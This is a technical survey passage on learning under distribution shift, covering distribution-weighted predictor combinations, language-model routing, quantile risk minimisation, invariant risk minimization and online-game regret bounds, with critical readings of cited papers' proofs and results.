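h_z(x) = Σ_g [ z_g D_g(x) / Σ_j z_j D_j(x) ] · h_g(x).

By Bayes' rule, the factor in brackets is the probability that x came from group g if the groups' shares were z. In the two-point example, h_A gets all the weight at point a and h_B gets all the weight at point b, so the loss is zero for any positive z.

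If the learner knows the mixture weights λ, it can set z = λ. Let D_λ(x) = Σ_g λ_g D_g(x), and suppose that the loss ℓ is convex in the prediction, so that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. With y(x) for the label of x, the loss of h_λ on the mixture is then

Σ_x D_λ(x) ℓ(h_λ(x), y(x)) ≤ Σ_x Σ_g λ_g D_g(x) ℓ(h_g(x), y(x)) = Σ_g λ_g R_g(h_g) ≤ ε.

The inequality holds because D_λ(x) cancels the denominator of the weights. A learner that can estimate λ after deployment can use these weights directly (see Estimating the current group mixture from unlabelled data).

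### One z for every mixture

When λ is unknown, a natural first attempt is to weight the predictors equally. Mansour and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most kε on every mixture, and that it can grow in proportion to k. With two groups it can reach 2ε − ε², as in the following example with ε = 10%.

| Input | Share of group A | Share of group B | h_A | h_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10% | 0% | Wrong | Irrelevant |
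| c | 90% | 10% | Right | Wrong |
| b | 0% | 90% | Irrelevant | Right |

At input c, equal weights give h_B a factor of 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1), or 10%. The combined predictor's loss is therefore 10% + 90% × 10% = 19% on group A and 1% on group B. Raising z_A to 99% lowers the loss on A to 10.1% and hardly affects B. Raising it to 100% would leave the rule undefined on b, so the formal rule mixes in a little of the uniform distribution to keep the denominator positive.

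The general proof also shifts weight towards the groups with high losses. Write L_g(z) for the loss of h_z on group g, and γ(z) = Σ_j z_j L_j(z) for the average of these losses with weights z. For a small number η > 0, consider the map that replaces each z_g by

(z_g L_g(z) + η/k) / (γ(z) + η).

The new weights again sum to one, and they change continuously with z. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any continuous map from this set of weights to itself leaves some point where it was. At such a z, each weight equals its own replacement. Dividing by z_g and rearranging gives

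L_g(z) = γ(z) + η − η/(k z_g) ≤ γ(z) + η for every group g.

No group's loss is then more than η above the average. This doesn't ensure that the losses are small, because a fixed average of the predictors can also have equal losses on all groups, such as the loss of 1/2 on each in the two-point example. With the distribution-weighted rule, however, the average γ(z) is the loss of h_z on the mixture with weights z. The rule's weights match that mixture, so by the previous argument γ(z) is at most ε plus a small term from the uniform part. Every group's loss is therefore at most ε + δ for any δ > 0 chosen in advance, and so is the loss on every mixture.

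A distribution-weighted combination can have a much lower worst-group risk than any single predictor in a fixed class. In the running example, f_1 has 5% error on A and f_2 has 5% error on B, while group DRO selects f_3, which has 12% error on both. If the groups share a label rule, the combination of f_1 and f_2 has an error of about 5% on every mixture. (For classification, the combination can choose f_1 or f_2 at random with probabilities equal to their weights, which makes the expected error linear in the weights.) Under a shared label rule, a predictor's error can differ between two groups only if their input distributions differ, and the combination uses that difference to weight the predictors. It does not reduce the training data needed, because learning k predictors separately still takes order dk/ε² examples.

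### What the groups must share

The proof requires a loss that is convex in the prediction, continuous and bounded by some M. It also assumes a single label rule for all the groups, and the right z depends on that rule, because the learner needs labels to compute L_g(z). Mansour and colleagues show that if the learner has only the predictors and the input distributions, one z guarantees a loss of at most 3ε + δ for every label rule under which each h_g has loss at most ε, provided the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For any two such rules and any mixture λ, the predictor h_λ is within ε of both rules, so the rules are within 2ε of each other. A combination built for one rule therefore has a loss at most 2ε higher under the other.

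*Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2017) allows groups to have different label rules in regression, but the guarantee weakens as the difference between each group's rule and the rule in the test data grows. Hoffman and colleagues later gave a version for predicted probabilities whose loss is at most ε + δ on every mixture, even when the rules differ. Its weights use D_g(x, y), the joint probability of the input and a candidate label.

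That second guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it can hold for outputs that are not a probability distribution. For the word that is an insult in one community and a greeting in the other, suppose each community's predictor gives the correct label probability 1. The rule puts all its weight on the first community's predictor for the label "insult" and on the second's for "greeting", so both labels get probability 1. Both have zero cross-entropy loss, but the "probabilities" sum to 2 and are useless as a forecast. The paper gives a normalised version with a bound of ε + δ, but it assumes a shared label rule. No predictor that uses only the input can do well on both communities in this example, so in practice the label rules must at least be close.

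### Test data outside the mixtures

The test distribution P may not be an exact mixture of the groups. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, bound the loss by how far P is from the nearest mixture Q. They measure this with

d_α(P‖Q) = [ Σ_x P(x)^α / Q(x)^(α−1) ]^(1/(α−1)),

the exponential of the Rényi divergence, which equals 1 when P = Q and grows as they move apart. For α = ∞ it is the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x) over all inputs. The combined predictor has loss at most

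[ d_α(P‖Q) · (ε + δ) ]^((α−1)/α) · M^(1/α) for every α > 1.

If no input is more than 1.5 times as common in P as in Q, then with α = ∞ a loss of 5% on Q guarantees a loss of at most about 7.5% on P. A smaller α gives a better bound when P and Q differ greatly but only on rare inputs. For example, suppose inputs that make up 0.01% of Q make up 1% of P, and the rest of P is distributed as in Q. The largest ratio is then 100, so α = ∞ gives a useless bound of 500%, while α = 2 gives about 31% for M = 1.

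The bound is nearly tight if d_α is all that the learner knows. For example, if P puts r times as much probability as Q on the inputs where the predictor is wrong, the loss becomes rε and the largest ratio of P to Q is r. If P contains any inputs that no group produces, d_α is infinite for every α > 1 and the bound doesn't limit the loss.

### Estimating the densities, or avoiding them

In practice the learner has to estimate D_g from data. Hoffman and colleagues bound the effect of estimation errors using the same divergence, this time between the estimates and the true distributions. If every estimated probability is within a factor of two of the truth, their bound for α = ∞ rises from ε to 4ε, for example from 5% to 20%. Even that accuracy is hard to reach for images or text.

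However, the rule depends only on the ratios between the groups' probabilities, so if all the estimates for an input are too high by the same factor, the error cancels. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict which group an input came from (*A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, 2020). If the groups supply equal shares of the training data, the classifier's ideal output for group g is D_g(x) / Σ_j D_j(x), which can replace D_g(x) in the rule. Training the classifier requires each input's group but not its label.

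Their bounds favour the classifier over kernel density estimation, a standard way of estimating each D_g separately. The classifier's sampling error shrinks as the total number of inputs grows, while that of the density estimates shrinks only as the number per group grows. Leaving aside the factors for estimation error, the bounds are kε for the classifier and ε^(1/4) M^(3/4) for the density estimates. With four groups, ε = 1% and M = 1, these are 4% and 32%. With 20 groups and ε = 5%, they are 100% and 47%, so the classifier's bound is not always smaller. The factor k seems to come from the proof, since the general theorem in the same paper gives about ε for an exact classifier.

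Brouwer's theorem does not show how to compute the fixed point z, so Hoffman and colleagues search for it by minimising the gap between the largest group loss and the z-weighted average of the group losses. They write this gap as a difference of convex functions and solve a sequence of convex problems. The method can stop at a local minimum, but the best possible gap is almost zero, so the learner can check whether it has succeeded.

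They tested this on three sets of digit images (house numbers, MNIST and USPS), training a separate network on each and using 200 labelled images per set to find z. Averaged over the single sets and their combinations, the combined predictor classified 94.7% of images correctly, against 84.0% for a plain average of the networks and 94.6% for a network trained on all the data together. Matching joint training without pooling the training sets is a strong result, though the three sets look so different that they are probably easy to tell apart.

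The advantage is smaller when Cortes and colleagues predict ratings from product reviews in four categories. On all four combined, the mean squared error was 1.59 with a classifier and 1.65 with either density estimates or a plain average. On DVD reviews alone, it was 1.75 with the plain average, 1.76 with the classifier and 1.88 with density estimates. A fixed average can fail badly in theory, but it does not when each predictor is still useful on the other groups.

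### Routing prompts to language models

A router that must pick one of several language models for each prompt faces a similar problem. In *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues treat k benchmark tasks as the groups and choose one expert model for each. For each prompt x, the router assigns every expert a probability, draws one expert, and runs only that model. Its regret on a mixture is the best single model's average score on that mixture minus its own, as in minimax regret optimisation.

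They train the router with the two-player algorithm from the previous section, so that tasks with high regret gain weight. With n_g prompts from task g, T rounds of training and a class F of possible routers, they prove that with high probability, for every mixture λ at once,

regret ≤ Σ_g λ_g · (regret of expert g on its own task) + O(√(Σ_g λ_g² log|F| / n_g)) + O(1/√T),

plus a smaller sampling term. If every expert is the best model for its own task, the first term is zero. The second is largest when the test data come entirely from the task with the fewest prompts.

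The class F must be convex and contain the distribution-weighted routers, which pick expert g with probability λ_g D_g(x) / Σ_j λ_j D_j(x), where each D_g is taken from the training sample. These routers are needed only in the proof, which uses them to show that for any mixture some router does as well as the experts do on their own tasks. Because the score is linear in the router's probabilities, an ordinary minimax theorem gives one router for all mixtures, without Brouwer's theorem or density estimates. The proof also assumes that the router's training method has sublinear regret, which raises the same difficulty for neural networks as in group DRO.

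Dann and colleagues ran the experiment on MixInstruct, a benchmark of five datasets with outputs from 11 open-source language models. They scored outputs with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The router started from Gemma 2B, a small language model. They compared adaptive task weights with fixed equal ones, and measured regret on the worst test domain against both the best expert for each prompt (option A in training) and the expert for the prompt's dataset (option B). The figures are averages over five seeds.

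| Option and training loss | Regret against dataset's expert, fixed → adaptive | Regret against best expert per prompt, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| A, linear | 1.65 → 0.49 | 4.60 → 4.28 |
| B, linear | 1.64 → 1.08 | 4.60 → 7.09 |
| A, logarithmic | −0.06 → −0.39 | 2.70 → 2.37 |
| B, logarithmic | 0.58 → 0.23 | 7.90 → 7.84 |

Adaptive weights reduced the regret that each option targets in all four rows, but in the second row, regret against the best expert per prompt rose from 4.60 to 7.09. Both kinds of regret are linear in the mixture, so the worst domain is a single dataset. On the dataset that produced the 7.09, the adaptive router must have scored at least 2.5 points lower than the fixed-weight router, and the fixed-weight router must have beaten that dataset's own expert by at least 1.4 points. Option B only requires the router to match each dataset's expert, so training lowered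 the score on a dataset where the router was ahead of the expert to reduce the shortfall on one where it was behind.

Option A did better on both measures with either training loss, but the paper does not report how much the results vary across seeds, and a difference as small as 7.90 versus 7.84 may be noise. Neither option is clearly better in theory. Option A has the stronger comparator, but when scores are noisy, the highest observed score for a prompt overstates what any expert can achieve on average.

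### Combining models that generate whole texts

In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) mix the probabilities that frozen expert models give to whole texts, instead of choosing one model. A gate takes a text x as input and sets the weight of each expert's probability for x. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio of a text's true probability to the model's.

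They prove that if the groups have no texts in common, any fixed weights have a worst-group loss of at least log Σ_g e^(ε_g), where ε_g is the loss of expert g on its own group. For perfect experts this is log k. No gate can beat this limit when the experts are perfect, although they present an input-dependent gate as the way to do so. A model's probabilities must sum to one over all texts, so at least one of k non-overlapping groups has a total probability of 1/k or less, and the loss on that group is at least log k. Their upper bound for the gate is also log Σ_g e^(ε_g) when all the test data come from one such group. A router avoids this loss because it receives a prompt, and its probabilities only have to sum to one for each prompt separately. For three groups, the loss is only about 1.1 per text, or 0.011 per token in a text of 100 tokens.

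The evidence for the gate is therefore mainly experimental. In one experiment, every sequence either counts up or counts down, and the gate combines one expert for each rule. When each rule supplied between 30% and 70% of the test data, the gate beat even a larger single model trained on the exact test mixture. When the mixture was more uneven, the single model won. A single model could in principle recognise the rule from the first two tokens, so where it lost, the cause was probably its training rather than a limit on what one model can represent.

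Cortes and colleagues also trained experts on Wikipedia, computer code and educational web pages, with about 20 million parameters in total. Over five random seeds, the gated model had an average loss of 4.99 per token, against 5.13 for a single model of the same size and 5.08 for a standard mixture-of-experts network, which trains its experts and its routing together. These differences are much larger than the spread between seeds. When the data split varied instead of the seed, the averages were 5.09, 5.31 and 5.25, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.27, so the gated model's advantage is much less certain.

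The gate must read a complete text before it can set the weights, so it cannot generate text one token at a time. Exact sampling takes about k candidate texts for each one accepted, and every expert has to evaluate every candidate. A small router avoids this because it is trained to imitate the gate using only the tokens so far. On the counting task, the router performed almost as well as the gate.

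## Test domains outside the training groups

Group DRO and the distribution-weighted rule both protect against new mixtures of the training groups. But a new hospital is rarely a mixture of existing hospitals, and without an assumption that links it to them, no learner can guarantee better than chance accuracy there. Theorists have tried three such assumptions. The first is that old and new domains are random draws from one population of domains. The second is that some relation between features and label holds in all domains. The third is that the risk in the new domain is a weighted sum of the training risks, with some negative weights.

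### Domains as random draws

Suppose the k training hospitals are drawn independently from a large population of hospitals, and the next hospital is another draw. Each hospital then counts as one observation, as a patient does in ordinary learning theory, and the sample size is k. Now suppose a predictor trained elsewhere is tested at k hospitals drawn the same way. If its risk exceeds some level t at a share γ of all hospitals, the chance that the test includes none of those high-risk hospitals is (1 − γ)^k. If the risk is below t at every tested hospital, 29 hospitals are therefore enough to conclude with 95% confidence that γ is at most 10%, but 299 are needed to conclude that it is at most 1%. Testing more patients per hospital does not reduce these numbers.

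*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) uses such draws to learn what a domain's inputs indicate about its labelling rule. The predictor takes an input x and a sample of unlabelled inputs from the same domain. In training, the learner pairs every labelled example with the inputs from its domain and fits a single function to all of these pairs, as *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) describes.

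In the earlier clinic example, the rate of coughing rose from 10.1% to 14%, which could mean a pneumonia prevalence of 5% or of 0.13%. The learner cannot tell which from the clinic's own data, but it can use labelled records from many other clinics. If prevalence was near 5% in the other clinics where 14% of patients coughed, the learner can infer this clinic's prevalence from its coughing rate alone. The earlier impossibility results still hold, because they concern a single training domain, which contains no information about how inputs and labelling rules vary together.

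As the number of domains, the examples per domain and the unlabelled test sample all grow, the error is guaranteed to approach the best value possible for a predictor that sees only inputs. If two communities use the same words equally often but with different meanings, the unlabelled sample doesn't help. The guarantee also applies to the average error over domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 25% can mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and errors on every example in the rest.

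### Limiting the share of bad domains

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, replace the average with a quantile. For a chosen level q, they look for the predictor with the smallest t such that

Pr( R_g(f) ≤ t ) ≥ q,

where the probability is over the random draw of the domain g. With q = 0.5 this minimises the median risk, and q = 1 is the worst case over all domains that can occur. An example from Dwork and colleagues shows the difference. One classifier has 30% error in every domain, and another has no error in half of the domains and 50% in the other half. ERM on the pooled data selects the second, whose average is 25%. Quantile risk minimisation selects the second for q up to 0.5 and the first for any higher q.

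In practice the learner has only k training risks, one per domain. Eastwood and colleagues smooth them into a continuous distribution whose upper tail extends beyond the largest training risk, and minimise its q-quantile. With k domains and n examples in each, they prove that with high probability, simultaneously for all predictors, this estimate is within ε_1 of the true quantile at level q − ε_2. A larger n shrinks ε_1, the error in the risk, but only a larger k shrinks ε_2, the error in the probability attached to that risk. If the domains are hospitals, making that probability more precise therefore requires more hospitals, not just more patients in each.

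The method was tested on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs in which each camera is a domain, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The figures below are average losses per camera, so lower is better.

| Training method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, q = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
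| Quantile, q = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, q = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO minimises the worst training risk, but its worst test risk is higher than ERM's. Training at q = 0.9 gives the lowest 90% quantile of test risk, as the theory predicts, and q = 0.99 gives the lowest worst test risk. But only two or three of the 243 training cameras lie above the 99% quantile, so training at q = 0.99 depends heavily on the shape of the smoothed tail.

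The results on a second dataset, of molecules, are harder to use. For group DRO, the paper lists the same quantiles as in the camera experiment. They imply a risk of at least 0.68 in three quarters of the domains, which contradicts the listed mean of 0.21. The comparison with ERM has no such inconsistency. Training at q = 0.99 reduces the worst risk from 16.04 under ERM to 7.16. However, the domains average only 3.6 molecules each, so the worst risk may reflect very few molecules.

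Dwork and colleagues introduce a measure, the domain shattering dimension G, to determine how many training domains a classifier needs. For a fixed error level τ and margin m, a class of classifiers shatters a set of domains if, for every split of the set into two parts, some classifier in the class has error below τ − m on every domain in the first part and above τ on every domain in the second. G is the size of the largest set of domains that the class can shatter.

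The learner picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over the training domains, as in group DRO. Assume that some classifier in the class has an error slightly below τ − m in every domain. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the population on which the chosen classifier has error above τ is at most of order

(G log² k + log(1/δ)) / k.

The proof treats each domain as one example, which is "bad" for a classifier if the classifier's error on it exceeds τ and "good" if that error is below τ − m. G then replaces the VC dimension in a standard argument. With G = 10, limiting bad domains to 5% requires on the order of 200 training domains, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A nearly matching lower bound holds for a slightly larger family of domains and a slightly lower error level. G is at most of order d log(1/m), and it can be much smaller if the domains are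 similar.

Group DRO can therefore guarantee something about an unseen domain only when there are many training domains and the new one is drawn from the same distribution. Both conditions often fail. Several popular benchmarks have only four or six domains, and Eastwood and colleagues warn that the test domains in the collection that includes iWildCam tend to be harder than the training domains. Hospitals that share data are also more likely than a randomly chosen hospital to be large research centres.

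### Relations that stay the same in every domain

A learner with few training domains needs a different kind of assumption. Eastwood and colleagues compared several methods on coloured digits, a standard test in which the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Because some labels are wrong, shape gives the right class 75% of the time in every domain. Colour matches the class in 80% and 90% of the images in the two training domains, but in only 10% of the test images. Following colour gives a lower error than following shape in both training domains, so group DRO provides no incentive to avoid colour. ERM classified 27.9% of the test images correctly and group DRO 29.0%, while a network trained on grey images reached 72.1%.

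*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), or IRM, proposes to look for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. Write Φ for the map from inputs to features and w for the classifier that uses them. The learner solves

min over Φ and w of the average training risk, subject to: w minimises R_g(Φ, w) for every training domain g.

Shape satisfies the condition, but colour does not, because a red image belongs to its usual class with probability 80% in one domain and 90% in the other, so no single prediction is optimal in both. The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty proportional to the squared gradient of each domain's risk with respect to w. This version reached 69.7% on the coloured digits when training started from an ERM solution and 52.5% when it started from random weights.

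The guarantees are much weaker than this example suggests. *Invariant Risk Minimization* has a theorem only for linear features, and the theorem requires a number of training domains proportional to the number of parameters in the feature map. Two domains were often enough in the paper's experiments.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) find exactly how many training domains invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs in a simple model. Each input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with d_e environmental features, whose average for each class differs between domains. All features have Gaussian noise, and the learner has unlimited data from each of k training domains. When inputs are a linear function of the features, IRM with linear features finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features if k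 > d_e. If k ≤ d_e, its solution relies on environmental features.

An example with two hospitals and two environmental features shows why. At the first hospital, image brightness averages +3 for sick patients and −3 for healthy ones, and the size of a text stamp on the image is noise. At the second, stamp size has those averages and brightness is noise. If the noise in both features has standard deviation 1, their sum averages +3 for the sick and −3 for the healthy at both hospitals. The sum therefore looks invariant, and a classifier that uses it has an error of 1.7%. At a third hospital, where brightness averages −3 for sick patients and the stamp is noise, the error is 98.3%. Training on that hospital too would have exposed the problem, because no combination of the two features looks the same at all three. In general, each training domain imposes one linear equation on the d_e coefficients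 of such a combination, so a misleading combination usually exists until k exceeds d_e. For images, d_e may be far larger than any realistic number of domains.

The problem is worse with nonlinear features. In high dimensions, the environmental features of each training domain concentrate in a small region. A flexible predictor can use the invariant features there and the environmental ones everywhere else. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a predictor is nearly optimal for the penalised objective. On almost all inputs from a sufficiently different domain, it behaves like the ERM solution, and its accuracy falls to almost zero if the environmental correlations are reversed. The same obstacle underlies the impossibility theorems.

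*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariant relation even in very simple problems modelled on the examples that motivated IRM, and can then do worse than ERM. The practical version is also extremely sensitive to sampling error.

Even a correct invariant predictor can have a larger error than a predictor whose error varies between domains. Eastwood and colleagues study a regression problem in which X_1 causes Y and Y causes X_2. Y equals X_1 plus noise of variance 2, and X_2 equals Y plus noise whose variance v changes between domains. Predicting Y by X_1 alone gives a mean squared error of 2 in every domain. Predicting it by X_1/3 + 2X_2/3 gives an error of 2/9 + 4v/9, which is 0.67 when v = 1 and exceeds 2 only when v is above 4. The invariant predictor is therefore the better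 choice only if domains with v above 4 are common or errors in them are especially harmful.

Quantile risk minimisation lets the developer choose between these two extremes, because a higher q puts more weight on the noisy domains. As q approaches 1, the smoothed tail penalises differences between the training risks so strongly that the method converges to a predictor with equal risk in every training domain. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this is the causal predictor if the relation is linear, the causal predictor has the same squared error in every domain, and the training domains vary enough to rule out other solutions. On the coloured digits, the method reached 71.4% accuracy.

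### Mixture weights below zero

A new domain may also continue a trend visible among the training domains. In their online-learning paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a definition of extrapolation proposed by Krueger and co-authors. The mixture weights still sum to one, but each may be as low as −α. The coloured test domain fits this definition. Under weights λ_1 and λ_2, colour matches the class in a share 0.8λ_1 + 0.9λ_2 of the images, so weights of 8 and −7 give 6.4 − 6.3 = 0.1, or 10%.

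For a single test domain, the worst case is again at a corner of the allowed set, where one training domain has weight 1 + (k − 1)α and all the others have weight −α. The learner therefore minimises

max_g [ (1 + kα) R_g(f) − α Σ_j R_j(f) ],

which penalises differences between the training risks. On the digits, this value is 20% + 10% × α for a classifier that follows colour and 25% for one that follows shape, whatever α is. The learner prefers shape as soon as α exceeds 1/2, long before it reaches the 7 that the actual test domain requires. Here a rough guess at α is enough.

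However, allowing weights down to −7 also allows the combination −7 and 8. Colour would then match the class in 160% of the images, and a classifier that follows colour would have an error of −60%, so no such domain can exist. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that these combinations may contain negative probabilities, and define them as weighted sums of risks instead. This definition matters a great deal when the game has many rounds.

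### The repeated game

Rosenfeld and colleagues model domain generalisation as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner's predictor has parameters β in a convex set. The k domains are fixed in advance, and the loss is strongly convex in β, so it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Each round t has three steps.

1. The learner chooses β_t.
2. The adversary chooses mixture weights λ_t.
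3. The learner sees the whole function f_t(β) = Σ_g λ_{t,g} R_g(β) and suffers the loss f_t(β_t).

The learner's goal is low static regret. It starts without training data, so the k domains only determine what the adversary may play. The adversary can play each domain once at the start to recover the usual problem, where the learner has already seen the training domains.

A natural strategy, follow-the-leader, plays the β with the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds. Because risk is linear in the mixture weights, this β has the lowest risk on the average of the mixtures so far, so follow-the-leader is ERM on the data from all previous rounds.

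When the weights are ordinary mixture weights, its regret is at most of order log T, by a short argument. Let F_t = f_1 + … + f_t, so that β_t minimises F_{t−1}. Adding up the rounds, most terms cancel and the regret equals

Σ_t [ F_t(β_t) − F_t(β_{t+1}) ].

Each bracket is the amount by which F_t(β_t) exceeds the minimum of F_t. The gradient of F_{t−1} at β_t is zero, so the gradient of F_t there equals that of f_t, which has length at most some L. If every f_t has curvature at least σ, then F_t has curvature at least tσ, so F_t(β_t) exceeds the minimum by at most L²/(2tσ). Summing these bounds over the T rounds gives a regret of at most (L²/2σ)(1 + ln T).

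No learner can improve on this rate in general, even though the learner knows all k domains and the adversary can only mix them. If the learner moves away from the current leader, the adversary plays the average mixture of the past, on which the leader is optimal. If the learner stays close to the leader, the adversary plays a mixture on which the loss has a steep slope there. Either way the regret grows by at least order 1/t, and Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain a lower bound of

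(g² σ_min / 16σ_max²) · log T.

Here σ_min and σ_max bound the curvature of the group risks, and g is the steepest slope the adversary can force, whatever β the learner chooses. The bound does not depend directly on the number of domains. If one predictor is optimal in every domain, g is zero and the bound vanishes.

### What the optimality of ERM means

ERM therefore has the best possible rate for this game. But low static regret means little when the domains need different predictors. Suppose every label is 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and the learner predicts a single number with squared loss. Follow-the-leader then predicts B's average share so far. After 500 rounds of A, it predicts 0. If the adversary switches to B in round 501, the loss is 1, the largest possible, yet the regret grows by only 1/501 because the best fixed predictor's total loss also rises. After 500 consecutive rounds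 of B, the learner still predicts only 1/2.

The learner's total regret over the 1,000 rounds is about 0.4, which is excellent by the theorem's standard. Its total loss is about 250, the same as if it had always predicted 1/2, while a learner that switched with the groups would have lost almost nothing. The theorem implies that after t rounds, one more round adds regret of order 1/t. This limits how far the learner falls behind one fixed predictor, but it does not bound the learner's risk in the next domain.

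Strong convexity is also essential. Suppose again that f_1 has 5% error on A and 30% on B, that f_2 has the reverse, and that the learner must choose one of them in each round. The first mixture is 75% A, after which the adversary alternates between pure B and pure A. After the first round f_1 leads by 12.5 points, so ERM chooses it for a round of pure B. That puts f_2 ahead by 12.5 points, so ERM chooses it for a round of pure A. ERM has 30% error in every round after the first, while either fixed predictor averages about 17.5%. ERM's regret therefore grows by 12.5 points per round, even though every test distribution is a mixture of the two groups. Neural networks and classification error both lack strong convexity, so the theorem does not cover them.

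The learner also sees all of f_t after each round, which corresponds to having unlimited labelled data from that round's mixture. A hospital that never learns the true diagnoses therefore cannot use follow-the-leader.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) is compatible with the result, although it argues that ERM can be insufficient even when the test domain is a mixture of the training domains. It bounds the test risk by a weighted sum of training risks plus a term for the distance between the test domain and the mixture with those weights, and argues that ERM may reduce the sum by learning shortcuts that increase the distance. But the distance is zero if the weights are those of the test domain itself, which leaves only the familiar problem that ERM trained at one mixture may do badly at another. ERM can still have low regret in the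 game, where it retrains after every round and competes only with a fixed predictor.

### Extrapolation in the repeated game

Once the adversary may use weights down to −α, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret if the adversary sees β_t before choosing. Take two domains with the strongly convex risks

R_1(β) = β² and R_2(β) = β⁴ + β²/(2α).

If |β_t| < 1, the adversary plays weights 1 + α and −α, which gives f_t(β) = (α + 1/2)β² − αβ⁴. This function is nonnegative for |β| < 1, so the learner's loss is too. If |β_t| ≥ 1, the adversary plays R_1 alone and the loss is at least 1.

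Suppose the first case occurs in n of the T rounds, so that the learner's total loss is at least T − n.

- If n ≤ T/2, the fixed choice β = 0 has no loss in any round, and the regret is at least T/2.
- If n > T/2, take the fixed choice with β² = 1 + 3/α. Its total loss is at most (T − 3n)β², which is below −T/2. The learner's total is at least 0, so the regret is again at least T/2.

The argument depends on a comparator with negative loss. With α = 1, the comparator is β = 2, and its loss in a round of the first kind is 6 − 16 = −10. However, the paper presents the risks as average squared errors, which cannot be negative.

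An adversary that must fix all its weights in advance is weaker, but achieving sublinear regret against it is still NP-hard. The proof encodes the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of connected vertices, let I be the identity matrix, and let β assign nonnegative weights summing to 1 to the vertices. Motzkin and Straus proved that the minimum of βᵀ(I + A)β is 1 divided by the size of the largest such set. For three vertices connected in a row, that set consists of the two ends, and putting weight 1/2 on each gives the minimum of 1/2.

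This function is not convex in general, but Rosenfeld and colleagues write it as (1 + α) times one strongly convex risk minus α times another. The adversary plays the same combination in every round. Estimating the size of the set to within a factor of two is NP-hard, and a fast learner whose average regret soon became small would do so by finding a nearly optimal β. The difficulty is purely computational, because after one round the learner has all the information about future rounds, and ERM would have no further regret if it could find the minimum.

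Rosenfeld and colleagues claim a lower bound of order √T on the regret of learners with unlimited computing power. They reduce the problem to prediction with expert advice, where a learner combines the forecasts of several experts and any method can be forced into regret of that order. But their proof includes the experts' forecasts for round t in the risk of the first domain, so that domain changes from round to round. The game fixes the domains in advance, so the proof as written applies to a different game.

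A different construction repairs the result with three fixed domains. Let β lie between −1 and 1, and let the risks be

R_1(β) = (β² + β)/(1 + α), R_2(β) = β²/α, R_3(β) = (β² − β)/(1 + α).

All three are strongly convex. The weights (1 + α, −α, 0) cancel the squares and give the loss β, while (0, −α, 1 + α) gives −β. If the adversary flips a fair coin each round to pick the sign, every learner has an expected total loss of zero. The best fixed β in hindsight is 1 or −1, depending on which sign came up more often, and its expected total loss over T rounds is about −0.8√T. Over 10,000 rounds, any learner's expected regret is about 80, so at least one fixed sequence of signs causes at least that much regret.

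The same three domains show that plain ERM is not optimal for extrapolation. The adversary can play β/2 in the first round, which is also an allowed combination, and then alternate between −β and β. The sum of past losses then alternates between β/2 and −β/2, so follow-the-leader alternates between −1 and 1 and incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the first. The best fixed choice has a total loss of −1/2, so ERM's regret is close to T, far above √T.

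After their proof, Rosenfeld and colleagues say that ERM remains minimax-optimal for extrapolation. They qualify this in the abstract of the published version, where they call ERM optimal "possibly with added structured noise". The noisy variant, follow-the-perturbed-leader, adds a random linear function to the past losses before minimising. With enough noise, small alternating changes rarely affect its choice, and earlier work shows that it has regret of order √T if the learner can solve the non-convex minimisation in each round.

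### Domains that cannot exist

These lower bounds do not require the adversary's test domains to be real distributions. The game assumes a loss that is strongly convex on every example. If a combination with negative weights is a probability distribution, then f_t is an average of such losses, so it is also strongly convex. The earlier argument for follow-the-leader then applies with different constants, and the regret is of order log T. In this model, extrapolation to real distributions therefore has the same regret rate as interpolation.

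This conclusion does not apply to the hard constructions, because their f_t is linear or curves downwards. To show that the first one can arise, Rosenfeld and colleagues give a regression problem with three possible examples. At α = 1, the adversary's combination gives these examples the "probabilities" 2, −1/3 and −2/3. The regression is convex but not strongly convex on one of the examples. Even so, with real distributions every f_t would be convex, and ordinary gradient descent would have regret of order √T without any hard computation.

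The claimed exponential gap between interpolation and extrapolation therefore concerns weighted sums of risks and gives little reason to think that generalising to a real new hospital is computationally hard. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves conclude that reweighting may be the wrong model for new domains.

### A guarantee relative to the evidence

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, make no assumption about the test domain and weaken the guarantee instead. Their example is a diagnostic tool that research hospitals develop for rural clinics with no data of their own. They assume that some classifier in the class has error at most s on each of the k training domains, and choose a threshold τ above s. The benchmark set contains every classifier with error at most τ on all training domains. On any new domain, the learner must do at least as well as the worst member of that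 set, up to a small slack ε.

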